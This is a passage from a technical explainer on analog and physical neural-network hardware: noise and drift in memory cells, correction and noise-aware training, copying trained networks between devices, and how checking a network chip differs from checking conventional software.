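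2. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a voltage on one row. Some chips keep the voltage constant and vary how long it stays on.
3. Each cell multiplies its voltage by its conductance, and the resulting currents in a column add up on a shared wire.
4. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of the wire turns the total into a whole number, and digital circuits rescale it.

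Suppose a column has two cells of 20 and 5 µS, and their rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The currents are 4 and 0.5 microamps, so the wire carries 4.5 microamps. For a full column with weights w and inputs x, the ideal result is

y = Σ wⱼxⱼ,

where the sum runs over all rows j. A conductance can't be negative, so chips commonly use two cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

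### The error in each step

Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, give a formula for what a real column returns. In simpler notation and without the digital scale factors, it is

y = R[ Σ (wⱼ(t) + rⱼ) × R(xⱼ) + d + n ].

R stands for the rounding in the converters, r for read noise in the cells, d for the effect of voltage lost along the wires, and n for noise in the output circuits. The weight that a cell actually holds at time t is roughly

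wⱼ(t) = (wⱼ + pⱼ) × (t/t₀)^(−vⱼ),

where p is the programming error and v describes how fast the cell drifts after a first measurement at time t₀.

| Source of error | When it changes |
|---|---|
| Programming error (p) | When the chip writes the weight again |
| Device variation, such as faulty cells or unequal drift rates | Mostly fixed for a given chip |
| Drift | Slowly, over minutes to months |
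| Voltage loss (d) | With the weights and inputs; it repeats if they do |
| Converter rounding (R) | With the value being rounded |
| Read noise (r) and output noise (n) | At every reading |

Programming error arises because a cell's value never exactly matches its target. The chip sends a pulse, reads the cell and repeats until the value is close enough. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, used this procedure on an IBM prototype whose cells store a value in a mixture of crystalline and glassy material. At a typical level, the standard deviation of the conductance was 0.94 µS, or 3.8% of the 25 µS maximum. The procedure failed to get 0.9% of the cells close enough to their targets.

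Some read noise changes slowly, so readings taken a moment apart tend to be more alike than readings taken a day apart, and there is no sharp line between noise and drift. Rasch and colleagues' simulator holds one part of the noise constant throughout a test and draws a new value of the other part for every multiplication.

Voltage loss is deterministic. Current flowing through a wire uses up some of the voltage, so each cell's contribution depends on all the other cells in its column. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast program for calculating this effect and compares it with a detailed circuit simulation of a 512-cell column. Without read noise, the error relative to the spread of the correct outputs was 2.54% in the detailed simulation and 2.51% in the fast program. Read noise, modelled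 on measurements of real cells, added about as much error as the voltage loss did. About half of the error in this column could therefore be calculated, at least by someone who knew every weight and input.

Converter rounding is also repeatable, but the error can be large. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) gives a formula for a 7-bit input converter in which the rounding error can reach 1/126 of the largest input. If the largest input is 100, the error can be as much as 0.79, which is large for an input near 1. Noise can also push a value across a nearby rounding boundary, so the final whole number may change even though the converter rounds consistently.

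*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined effect of these errors on a new chip from IBM and Micron, which stores weights in flash memory at 16 levels of conductance. The standard deviation of the output error was 4.1% of the largest output. That is about as accurate as exact arithmetic with weights of between 3 and 4 bits. The paper lists 2.7% and 7.4% for two earlier phase-change chips. These figures combine errors that would recur with errors that wouldn't, so a tester can't tell from them how closely a second run would match the first.

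The accuracy a network loses on an analog chip also depends on the task. On the IBM and Micron chip, an image classifier lost 0.43 percentage points compared with software when it sorted pictures into 10 classes, and 3.23 points when it sorted them into 100.

### Why one correction factor isn't enough

In phase-change cells, the glassy material slowly settles after writing, and the conductance falls. Engineers describe this with the formula

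G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−v),

where G is the conductance and v is the drift exponent. Take v = 0.05 and a first measurement one minute after writing. A day has 1,440 minutes, so after one day the conductance is 1440^(−0.05), or about 0.70, of its first value. Drift then slows down, because only the ratio of the two times matters. Between the first day and the end of the first year, the cell loses about 26% of what remained.

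Joshi and colleagues measured an average exponent of about 0.06. They wrote the 361,722 weights of an image classifier onto the prototype, read them back repeatedly for a day, and ran the network in software with the values they read. Without any correction, accuracy fell from 93.75% to 10% within about 1,000 seconds, no better than guessing among the 10 classes. The shrinking weights had weakened the signals in every layer until little got through.

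The simplest remedy is to measure the total current of some columns at a fixed voltage soon after writing, and again later. The ratio of the two gives one correction factor for the whole array. With this correction, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 92.6% for the day.

The factor can't restore every cell, because the cells drift at different rates. Here are three cells that all start at 10 µS:

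| Drift exponent | Conductance after one day | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8.0 µS | 11.5 µS |
| 0.05 | 7.0 µS | 9.9 µS |
| 0.07 | 6.0 µS | 8.6 µS |

Their total has fallen from 30 to 21 µS, so a correction factor of 1.43 brings it back to 30 µS. A column with three equal inputs then gives the right answer, but the result is 15% too high if only the first input is on and 14% too low if only the third is on. According to *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*, the errors left after such a correction behave like a random walk away from each cell's intended value.

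A finer correction uses batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that shifts and scales each output using averages recorded during training. Joshi and colleagues remeasured these averages by sending 2,600 training images through the network with its drifted weights. This gave each column its own correction and kept accuracy above 93.5% for the day. However, each column contains hundreds of cells, and a single correction can't undo their separate errors.

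Corrections also go out of date. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, on phase-change cells and recalibrated its batch normalisation only once, one second after writing the cells. Five days later its accuracy was 7.2%, compared with 76.1% in ordinary arithmetic.

Memory cells can be designed to drift less. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) placed a thin conducting layer beside the phase-change material so that current can bypass the part that drifts. The median drift exponent of 64 cells was 0.006. A cell with that exponent would keep about 96% of its conductance between one minute and one day. Matrix multiplications on a small test array reached just over 5 bits of precision.

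### Sixty days of leaking charge

Flash-type cells drift in the opposite direction. A floating-gate cell controls its current with electric charge held on an insulated part of a transistor, and the current rises as this charge leaks away. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (July 2026), Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues set cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nanoamps, stored the chip at room temperature, and measured the cells again after 10, 30 and 60 days.

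They described the change from the original current I₀ to the new current I as

log₁₀ I = m × log₁₀ I₀ + q + χ.

The numbers m and q give the average change. The last term, χ, is a random number that differs from cell to cell and follows a bell curve whose spread depends on the current and the time since writing.

Brazzini and colleagues did the rest of the work in simulation. They first applied only the average drift to VGG-10, an image classifier. This makes all simulated chips of the same age identical, so one run is enough to find their accuracy. They then added the random term and ran 500 trials, drawing new values for all the cells each time. The spread of the results shows how much accuracy would vary among chips with the same average drift.

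Two corrections were tested. Changing the read voltage compensates for the average rise in current, and recalibrating the batch normalisation corrects some of what remains. The classifier was 93.7% accurate in ordinary arithmetic.

| Days since writing | Recalibration only | Recalibration and voltage change | Gain from the voltage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.3 ± 0.2% | 92.5 ± 0.1% | 1.2 points |
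| 30 | 86.9 ± 0.5% | 92.2 ± 0.2% | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 59.6 ± 1.3% | 91.4 ± 0.3% | 31.8 points |

A second network, which sorted images into 100 classes, had an accuracy of 82.1% in ordinary arithmetic. After 60 days, it reached 45.9% with recalibration only and 78.3% with both corrections. Brazzini and colleagues conclude that a chip needs both, because the voltage change can't remove random differences between cells. Recalibration, which they credit with compensating for those differences, can correct only their effect on each output's average and spread. That is probably why the two networks were still 2.3 and 3.8 points below their accuracy in ordinary arithmetic.

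In the last row, the classifier's accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points between trials, even though nobody could predict the current a particular cell would carry after 60 days. Accuracy varied so little because each output adds up the currents of many cells, and their random errors partly cancel.

### Language models that write as they run

An engineer can measure and correct a network's weights because they stay in place for a long time. A language model also stores data that changes with every token. For each earlier token, it keeps two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which its attention layers use in choosing the next token. If the chip stores these lists in analog cells, each new entry has its own programming error, and the model uses the entry almost immediately.

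Feng, Zhou and colleagues studied this problem with nine language models in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (also July 2026). They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Average perplexity rose from 11.06 without noise to 33.91 with all keys and values in noisy cells.

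The damage depended on which tokens the noise affected. Models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they contain, so an error in those tokens spreads to everything that follows. The most recent tokens matter because they carry the immediate context. Feng and colleagues kept the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and left the others in analog cells. Average perplexity fell to 11.95.

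The two smallest models account for much of the large average effect. Llama 3.2 1B went from 15.42 to 100.78 with noise and back down to 17.85 with protection, whereas OLMo 7B only went from 16.11 to 17.33 and back down to 16.32. Without the two smallest models, the benefit of protection is still clear but much smaller, with averages of 10.2 with no noise, 17.6 with noise and 10.7 with protection.

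The results of two simpler remedies fit the distinction between fixed and random errors. A method called k-b calibration, apparently a correction of scale and offset, lowered the average only to 27.80. Averaging repeated readings, which unlike calibration reduces errors that change from one reading to the next, lowered it to 12.82. Feng and colleagues estimate that averaging would use 30% more energy, compared with 3% for protecting selected tokens.

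Feng and colleagues fitted their noise model to measurements from hundreds of chips and checked it against further measurements. The modelled and measured distributions differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.003, where 0 means identical, so the model matched the sizes of the errors very closely. This doesn't show that errors in neighbouring cells are independent, and errors that all had the same sign would not cancel in a sum. The study also did not include running a language model on an analog chip.

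Temperature also affects the noise, which in their model is four times as strong at 100 °C as at 25 °C. At 100 °C, Qwen3-8B solved 42.7% of a set of school mathematics problems without protection and 80.2% with it. Predicting an analog chip's output therefore requires knowing its temperature as well as how long ago it stored its data.

### Training a network to tolerate noise

Engineers can also train the network to tolerate the chip's errors. In noise-aware training, the computer adds new random errors to the weights at each step, calculates the output with these altered weights, and adjusts the original ones. This favours weights that still give good answers when each is slightly wrong. Engineers need to know only the typical size of the errors, so they can put one trained network on many chips, whereas training on the device itself fits a network to that device.

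Joshi and colleagues added errors of 3.8% during training, the level they had measured on their prototype. After a simulated transfer to the chip, their small classifier scored 93.7%, less than 0.2 percentage points below its accuracy in ordinary arithmetic. Networks trained in the usual way were the least accurate after the transfer.

Rasch and colleagues tried a more detailed version on 11 networks for images, speech and text, all in simulation. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means matching the original network. One simulated hour after the weights were written to the chip, the networks fell short of the original by an average of 11.3% without noise-aware training and 1.1% with it. Five of the networks with the training came within 1% of the original. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of images in ordinary arithmetic, 36.5% on the simulated chip without noise-aware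 training and 24.8% with it. After a simulated year, the error rate with the training rose to 27.2%.

Training with noise works less well against errors that don't resemble that noise. Luquin and colleagues found that training with simple random noise protected two language networks against read noise and converter rounding, but was less effective against voltage loss, which changes systematically with the inputs.

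Karfakis and Gupta rearrange the calculation to avoid the expense of retraining a large model. One unusually large weight forces all the others into a small part of the conductance range, where a given error in µS does more harm. Their method mixes the weights so that none is much larger than the rest, and digital circuits then undo the mixing. In exact arithmetic, this would not change the answer. In a simulation of resistive memory one day after writing, the language model Phi-4 scored 27.0% on a set of tests without this method and 72.2% with it, compared with 74.4% in ordinary arithmetic.

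All these methods aim for stable accuracy, not identical outputs. Two chips that each label 93% of images correctly could disagree on as many as 14% of them. Even when the labels agree, the values used to compute them may differ. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) simulated a small image transformer with 30 sets of random errors. At one noise level, noise-aware training raised its accuracy from 10.1% to 71.5%, but the trained network often reached the correct label while attending to quite different parts of the image from the noise-free version. An auditor who compared intermediate values would find large differences even though the network was working well.

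At the lowest noise level tested, ordinary noise-aware training reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 85.0%. Training a network to tolerate noise can therefore make it slightly less accurate if the chip is less noisy than expected.

### Predicting a distribution

For an analog chip, a useful prediction gives an average output and a spread. How wide the spread is depends on whether anyone has measured the chip. Take a column with 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and suppose that each weight has a programming error with a standard deviation of 0.04 and read noise of 0.01. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

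- Before anyone measures the chip, the standard deviation of the output is √(100 × (0.04² + 0.01²)), or about 0.41.
- Once someone has measured every stored weight accurately, only the read noise remains uncertain, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.01²), or 0.10.

The second prediction is four times as precise, but it applies to one chip and gets worse as the cells drift. The first applies to any chip of the same design, and it is the only one available to someone who has never had access to the chip.

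There is good evidence that engineers can describe such distributions for phase-change memory over short periods. Joshi and colleagues built a statistical model of their cells, and it reproduced both the spread of stored values and the classifier's accuracy throughout the one-day experiment. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) reports a similar model for IBM's HERMES chip, fitted to its measured programming error, noise and drift. The evidence is thinner for larger networks and longer times, where most published results combine measured cells with simulated networks:

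| Study | Measured on physical chips | Calculated in software |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | All matrix multiplications of an image classifier | The classifier's other operations |
| Joshi and colleagues | Stored weights over one day | The classifier's arithmetic and all one-year results |
| Brazzini and colleagues | Cell currents over 60 days | The accuracy of both classifiers |
| Feng and colleagues | Errors on hundreds of chips | All nine language models |
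| Rasch and colleagues | Noise and drift of phase-change cells | All 11 networks |

Some hardware experiments have been larger. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, IBM researchers put a speech network with 45 million weights onto more than 140 million phase-change cells. The language models in the 2026 simulations have up to 32 billion weights.

Rare outputs are harder to predict than typical ones. Rasch and colleagues assume bell-shaped noise because it is quick to simulate, and acknowledge that more physically realistic models would be more accurate. A bell curve may fit most errors well but underestimate the extreme ones. A few bad cells can also matter more than one would expect from the average error. In their simulations, some large image networks lost noticeable accuracy when only 0.05% of the cells were stuck at a random or maximum value,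 which is about 130 cells in a 512 × 512 array. Estimating how often a chip will make a dangerous mistake therefore requires many outputs from real chips, because a good match on average accuracy is weak evidence about such cases.

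## Can a network trained on one physical device be copied to another?

A trained network can be copied to another device, but the copy is often less accurate, because training on an analog or optical device adapts the settings to that device's flaws. In one simulated test, accuracy fell from 92% to 59% when the settings were copied to other devices of the same design. Training that allowed for differences between devices kept accuracy at 95%. A chip that keeps learning during use is even harder to copy, because its weights depend on everything it has processed.

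### How a small modelling error grows

A company can train a digital network once and load the same weights onto a million phones. To do the same with physical devices, engineers can train a simulation on an ordinary computer and then load the resulting settings, such as voltages or light patterns, into the real devices.

*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how a small simulation error can grow from layer to layer. Suppose each layer of the device turns its input x into 2x^1.1, but the simulation uses 2.01x^1.1. After one layer, the simulated output is about 0.5% too high. The next layer multiplies this error by 1.1 and adds its own 0.5%, for a total of 1.05%. The error reaches 3% after five layers and about 30% after twenty.

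They call this "only a toy example", and how fast the error grows depends heavily on the formula. With x in place of x^1.1, the error after twenty layers would be about 10%, and with the square root of x, it would level off at about 1%.

Wright and colleagues are more worried about errors that build up during training, which can take 100,000 steps or more. If the simulated output is above its target while the real output is below, a training step moves the settings the wrong way, and the next step starts from those settings.

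### Training with the real device

Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a given setting changed slightly. For a digital network, the computer calculates all the gradients together from the network's equations. Measuring them on a physical device would require changing one setting at a time and rerunning the device, so a million settings would take a million runs.

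Physics-aware training, which Wright and colleagues introduced, uses the real device for the output and a digital model only for the gradients:

1. The computer sends a training example and the current settings to the device.
2. The device produces an output, which instruments measure.
3. The computer compares this output with the correct one and calculates the error.
4. The digital model estimates the gradients.
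5. The computer adjusts the settings to reduce the error and starts again with another example.

A device with one setting might output 1.8 times that setting, while the model of it assumes 2 times. If the target output is 9, training in simulation gives a setting of 4.5, at which the real device outputs 8.1. In physics-aware training, the computer measures that output, finds it 0.9 too low, and uses the model's factor of 2 to raise the setting by 0.45. The output is then 8.91. Further steps bring the setting to 5 and the output to 9, because the model still gives the right direction for each change even though its factor is wrong.

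Wright and colleagues tested physics-aware training on a five-layer optical network in which each layer sent a laser pulse through a crystal. The network had to tell seven spoken vowels apart. It got 93% right after this training but only about 40% right after training in simulation, even though the digital model predicted the crystal's output very accurately.

A newer experiment found a smaller but clear benefit from physics-aware training. In *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a thin optical slab whose properties change where a projector shines light on it. They trained the projected pattern to send four beams to four chosen outputs and measured crosstalk, the light that leaks into the wrong outputs. The worst crosstalk was about 1% of the intended beam's power (−20 decibels) with physics-aware training and about 3% (−15 decibels)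 with training in simulation.

This comparison used a slightly less accurate digital model than the main experiment, where physics-aware training reached −27 decibels. A better model therefore probably helps even when the real device is part of the training. Collecting the data for the main model took about 43 hours, but training for each new task then took only 10 to 20 minutes.

Physics-aware training can fail when its model of the device is poor. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated an optical chip with large manufacturing errors but took the gradients from a model of a perfect chip. Physics-aware training reached 67.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, slightly worse than the 69.1% from training in simulation alone. Dual adaptive training, a related method that also learns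 to correct the model, reached 92.3%.

### What happens on a twin device

In the one-setting example, training on the device raised the setting from 4.5 to 5. Suppose a twin device multiplies by 2.2 instead of 1.8. The correction for the first device's flaw then increases the twin's error, because the target is 9 and the twin returns 11 at a setting of 5, compared with 9.9 at 4.5.

Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derive a general rule for small manufacturing errors. Let L be the average squared error on real chips when the settings suit the perfect design. If training on one chip removes a fraction f of this error, the averages become

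(1 − f)L on that chip and (1 + f)L on other chips.

On average, the other chips lose as much as the training chip gains. In simulations, the gap between the training chip and the others was 97% of the predicted size at a moderate level of variation and 72% at four times that level, so the rule gets less accurate as chips differ more.

Training can also account for the differences from the start. Bashir and colleagues drew 16 new random chips at every training step and adjusted one group of settings to work well on all of them. Xu and colleagues' sharpness-aware training is designed to find settings that still work when changed slightly. At each step, the computer finds the nearby settings that would increase the error most, calculates the gradients there, and uses those gradients to update the original settings.

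In *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with real memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past voltages. They left the memristors unchanged and used measurements from several devices to train only the weights in the final sum of the memristors' responses.

| Test | Trained and run on the same device | Moved to another device | Trained to allow for variation, then run on another device |
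|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: handwritten digits, simulated | 92.3% | 58.6% | 95.2% |
| Bashir and colleagues: banknotes, simulated, largest variation | At least 99.9% | 67.9% | 93.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: spoken digits, real niobium oxide memristors | 88% | 13.8% | 89.4% |

The first row compares dual adaptive training with a combination of sharpness-aware and physics-aware training. The combination scored 96.1% on the device it was trained on. All three tests show a large loss that better training mostly prevents, but only the memristor test used physical devices, and it trained just one layer.

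Zhang and colleagues' main test, on titanium oxide memristors, is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the three memristors in the test set also appeared, in the same positions, in one of the three training sets. Accuracy on the test set was 81.8% after training on that set alone, 28.2% and 67.8% after training on each of the other two, and 92.4% after training on all three.

Copying a network reduces accuracy less when the devices are more alike. At less than 1.5 times the moderate level of variation, all the methods that Bashir and colleagues tested averaged more than 99.5% accuracy on other chips. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) assumed much smaller manufacturing errors than Xu and colleagues did. Moving the network's settings from a perfect simulated chip to a flawed one lowered accuracy only from 84.96% to 83.54%.

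A change in temperature can have a similar effect to a change of device. Xu and colleagues calibrated a real optical chip at 22 °C and ran it at 20 °C. Its accuracy was 52% with ordinary training and 91% with sharpness-aware training.

### Copying the function instead of the settings

Two devices may need different settings to do the same calculation. In *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware*, Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly (2022) copy a network exactly between simulated optical chips by giving each chip its own settings. Their chips consist of interferometers, which split two beams of light, delay one of them and recombine them. An ideal splitter divides the light equally, but real ones are typically off by about 2%.

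An ideal interferometer can use any phase shift from 0 to π radians, but an imperfect one can reproduce only part of that range. If each splitter's error is at most an angle ε, even the worst interferometer can reproduce the phase shifts between 4ε and π − 4ε. For splitters that are off by 2%, ε is about 0.02, so the range is 0.08 to 3.06 instead of 0 to 3.14.

Vadlamani and colleagues train a simulated chip made entirely of worst-case interferometers, so the network learns to use only operations that those interferometers can perform. Any chip with smaller splitter errors can then carry out the same function, once someone recalculates the phase settings to account for those errors. In simulation, the restriction reduced accuracy only slightly for splitter errors of up to 10%.

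The method requires calibrating every chip but not retraining it. It deals only with fixed errors, so noise would still make the outputs of two real chips differ slightly.

### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022 abandoning copying altogether for some hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his argument that if learning makes use of unknown properties of one device, such as irregular connections, the learned settings are useful only on that device. Hinton calls such a computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because all processors of a given type carry out the same set of instructions, so any of them can run the program.

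Kleiner points out that a "mortal" computation could be either an ordinary one whose details outsiders don't know or one that a conventional computer can't perform at all. The optical results fit the first meaning, since a network can be copied once someone has measured the chips' flaws. Whether a network is mortal may then depend largely on how much measurement its owner is willing to pay for.

The main argument for accepting mortality is that it saves energy, but a better one is that manufacturers could use cheap, irregular devices without making them match or finding out exactly how they work. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) expect the hardware to be cheaper to make. They also note that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. But a chip that computes inside its memory saves that energy even if its network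 can be copied, as with the noise-trained networks described earlier.

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss building a very large network into a block of glass or a similar material. They roughly estimate that such a device, which nobody has built, would use 10,000 to 100 million times less energy per answer than digital hardware running a network of the same size. They quote Hinton's view that mortal computation "may be the only option" for running a trillion-weight network on a few watts, but they would prefer copies that need no individual tuning.

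A network that works only on its original device creates serious practical problems. If the device breaks, its owner has no backup that will work on a replacement. A new device trained on the same data may match the original's accuracy without giving the same answer to every input. Engineers can't test an identical copy to destruction while the original stays in service, and an outside investigator can't rerun a disputed calculation on independent hardware. *Physical Foundation Models* adds that radiation or repeated heating and cooling could slowly change each device differently, so operators would have to keep testing every one.

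*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a network must be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the analog system that will run it. This seems too strong as a general rule, given the transfer results above, but it is a sensible default for hardware whose variation nobody has measured.

### Chips that keep learning

Some chips change their own weights while in use, so the function such a chip computes depends on its history, including the order of its inputs. Suppose a chip stores one weight, starting at 0, and moves it halfway towards each new reading. Readings of 4 and then 8 move the weight to 2 and then 5, but the same readings in reverse order leave it at 4. An investigator who has both readings but not their order can't tell whether the final weight was 5 or 4.

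The operator of a digital chip such as Loihi can in principle reconstruct a trained network exactly, even though the chip's learning rule rounds at random. This requires the starting state, the inputs in order, and the state of the random number generator. The operator can also copy the weights to another chip at any time, because they are stored as whole numbers.

Analog learning is harder to replay. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) measured how 1,189 phase-change cells and 1,268 memristors responded to repeated identical pulses. The size of each change was partly random and partly dependent on the cell's current state. They then simulated a learning method that sends single pulses without checking the result. On the phase-change cells, it scored 82.5% on an image test with an average of 6.4 pulses per cell, while conventional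 training needed 378 pulses to score 82.2%. The network learned well even though nobody could have calculated its weights from the inputs alone.

Regular readouts limit this uncertainty. If each pulse adds 1 unit on average, with an independent random error of 0.5 units, the standard deviation after 100 pulses is √100 × 0.5 = 5 units. If the chip reads the cell accurately after every 10 pulses, the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.6 units. These readouts take time and energy, which the single-pulse method was meant to save.

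A useful log would therefore differ between the two kinds of chip:

| What to record | Digital weights | Analog weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Every weight and other stored value | A readout of every cell, with the time and temperature |
| Inputs and feedback | All of them, in order, with their timing | The same |
| Learning rule | Software version and settings | The same, plus calibration settings |
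| Random changes | The random number generator's state | Every pulse sent, and regular readouts of the cells |
| Outputs | A hash is enough to check a replay | The measured values, because a rerun would have new noise |

For a chip with a million weights, storing an hourly readout at one byte per weight would take only 24 megabytes a day. The inputs may take far more space, especially if they are video, and they may contain private information.

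An operator could avoid much of this logging by letting the chip learn only at set times. *Physical Foundation Models* suggests something similar for devices that can't learn. They would record surprising events, and people would select from these records to train and test the next generation. A learning chip could likewise store new examples, update its weights overnight, and keep them fixed the next day. The operator would then need one readout per update to know which weights were in use, plus occasional checks for drift.

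## How does checking a neural network chip differ from checking a conventional program?

Engineers check a conventional program against written requirements and can link each line of code to one of them. They can't do this with a trained network, because its behaviour comes from weights that have no individual meaning. They therefore depend much more on tests. Repeatability is a smaller difference, since conventional programs can also vary between runs and a digital network chip can repeat a result exactly. An exact rerun lets an investigator see every number in the computation, but it doesn't explain the result in a way that applies to other inputs.

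### Checking a valve limiter

Suppose a program limits how far a valve in a chemical plant can open. It receives a requested opening in percent and the pressure in bar. It has four written requirements:

1. The opening must never exceed 80%.
2. Above 6 bar, the opening must not exceed 40%.
3. A request below 0 counts as 0.
4. Any other request passes through unchanged.

The code is short:

```
max = 80
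if pressure > 6:  max = 40
if request > max: return max
if request < 0:   return 0
return request
```

To check a conventional program, an engineer traces each line of code to a requirement and confirms that every requirement has been implemented. A colleague then reads the code and might notice a 60 where the requirement has a 6. Engineers next test the program against the requirements, which give the right answer for each test and so serve as the test oracle.

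Each "if" can turn out true or false, which makes six branches. Four tests exercise them all:

| Request | Pressure | Right answer | Branches exercised so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 3 of 6 |
| 90 | 5 | 80 | 4 of 6 |
| −10 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| 50 | 7 | 40 | 6 of 6 |

Ashmore and Sharp (2022) explain in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* that counting the branches the tests run helps to find behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a technician added a first line that returns 100 if the request is exactly 99. All four tests still pass, but the coverage tool reports that they ran only seven of the eight branches. An engineer looks up the untested branch and finds no requirement for it.

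Safety standards often require a stricter measure called MC/DC, which *EQ-Robin* (2025) describes. If the limit also dropped to 40% when a sensor failed, testers would have to show that high pressure and sensor failure can each change the outcome on its own. Branch coverage alone could leave the sensor failure untested.

Ashmore and Sharp point out that branch coverage assumes a program's different behaviours come from its code, not its data. If the limiter looked up its limit in a table of 100 pressures, one test would run the line that reads the table but leave 99 entries untested. The problem is much greater for a neural network, because nearly all of its behaviour is in its data.

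### The same steps for a network

Ashmore and Sharp note that engineers may prefer conventional software when the requirements are this complete. A network makes more sense if the valve has to respond to a camera picture of foam in a tank. Engineers can write "keep the foam below the rim", but they can't list every pattern of pixels that counts as foam. Instead, they might collect 10,000 pictures and ask experienced operators for the right valve opening for each. The pictures and the operators' answers then serve as part of the requirements. If all the pictures show the tank in daylight, nothing specifies what the network should do at night.

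Tracing fails because of training, not because the program is a network. An engineer can build a limiter for requirements 1 and 3 by hand from two neurons:

output = ReLU(r) − ReLU(r − 80)

Here r is the request, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A request of 90 gives 90 − 10 = 80, and a request of −10 gives 0. One neuron keeps the output from going below zero, and the other keeps it from exceeding 80. Training rarely produces a network in which each neuron has such a clear purpose. A trained network might approximate the same curve by adding up 50 slightly different bends, and no single weight would then correspond to the 80% limit.

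*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also argues that nobody can trace a requirement to a network's weights, but it combines this with the complaint that language models pick words at random. An engineer can turn off the random choice, but doing so doesn't make it any easier to trace a requirement to the weights.

Reviewers can still read the training code and inspect the pictures, but they would learn very little from reading a million weights. The correct output is also harder to define. One operator might choose an opening of 35% and another 40%, so the test needs a tolerance. A failed test is less helpful with a network than with the limiter. In the limiter, it leads to a faulty line, which an engineer can often correct without affecting other cases. Retraining a network can change every weight, so the engineer has to repeat all the earlier tests.

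Branch coverage is nearly complete after a test with one picture, because the program mostly runs the same loops of multiplication and addition for every input. Coverage would be just as complete if all the weights were random numbers.

Researchers have therefore proposed measuring which neurons the tests activate, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes. This can point testers to conditions they haven't tried, but a high coverage score is weak evidence that the network works correctly. For example, in the two-neuron limiter, a request of −10 leaves both neurons inactive and a request of 90 activates both. Those two tests put each neuron in both states without trying an ordinary request such as 50.

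Ashmore and Sharp keep the same three goals for a network but change the methods:

| What could go wrong | Conventional program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The developer misunderstands a requirement | Precise requirements, with tests written separately from the code | Relevant training data, interpretable behaviour and independent tests |
| Expected behaviour is missing | A test for every requirement | Realistic tests that penalise serious mistakes more heavily |
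| Unexpected behaviour is present | Branch coverage and tests for problems such as overflow | Varied data, and tests that include inputs from a faulty camera |

They also suggest testing the trained network on the chip that will run it, because engineers often develop a network on one type of processor and deploy it on another.

### A network with a complete specification

The conventional steps can work well if someone has already written down every right answer. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions, uses a table that is too large for current aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compressed simplified versions of this table into small networks. The table served as both the requirements and the test oracle.

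The team checked every combination of inputs in the tables, about 2.2 million for turns and 36.5 million for climbs and descents. On average, the networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of the combinations for turns and 97.77% of those for climbs and descents. The system stores the right advice for the remaining combinations and checks this list before using a network. It therefore gives the right advice for every combination in the tables, however many mistakes the networks make.

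The guarantee covers only those combinations. Real measurements fall between them, and the system rounds each one to the nearest. The full ACAS X has far more combinations. If two pieces of advice are nearly tied, a chip that rounds differently could turn a right answer into a wrong one that isn't on the list, so engineers would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's own chip or show that that chip computes the same bits.

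No one could test a neural network on every possible camera image. Even a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

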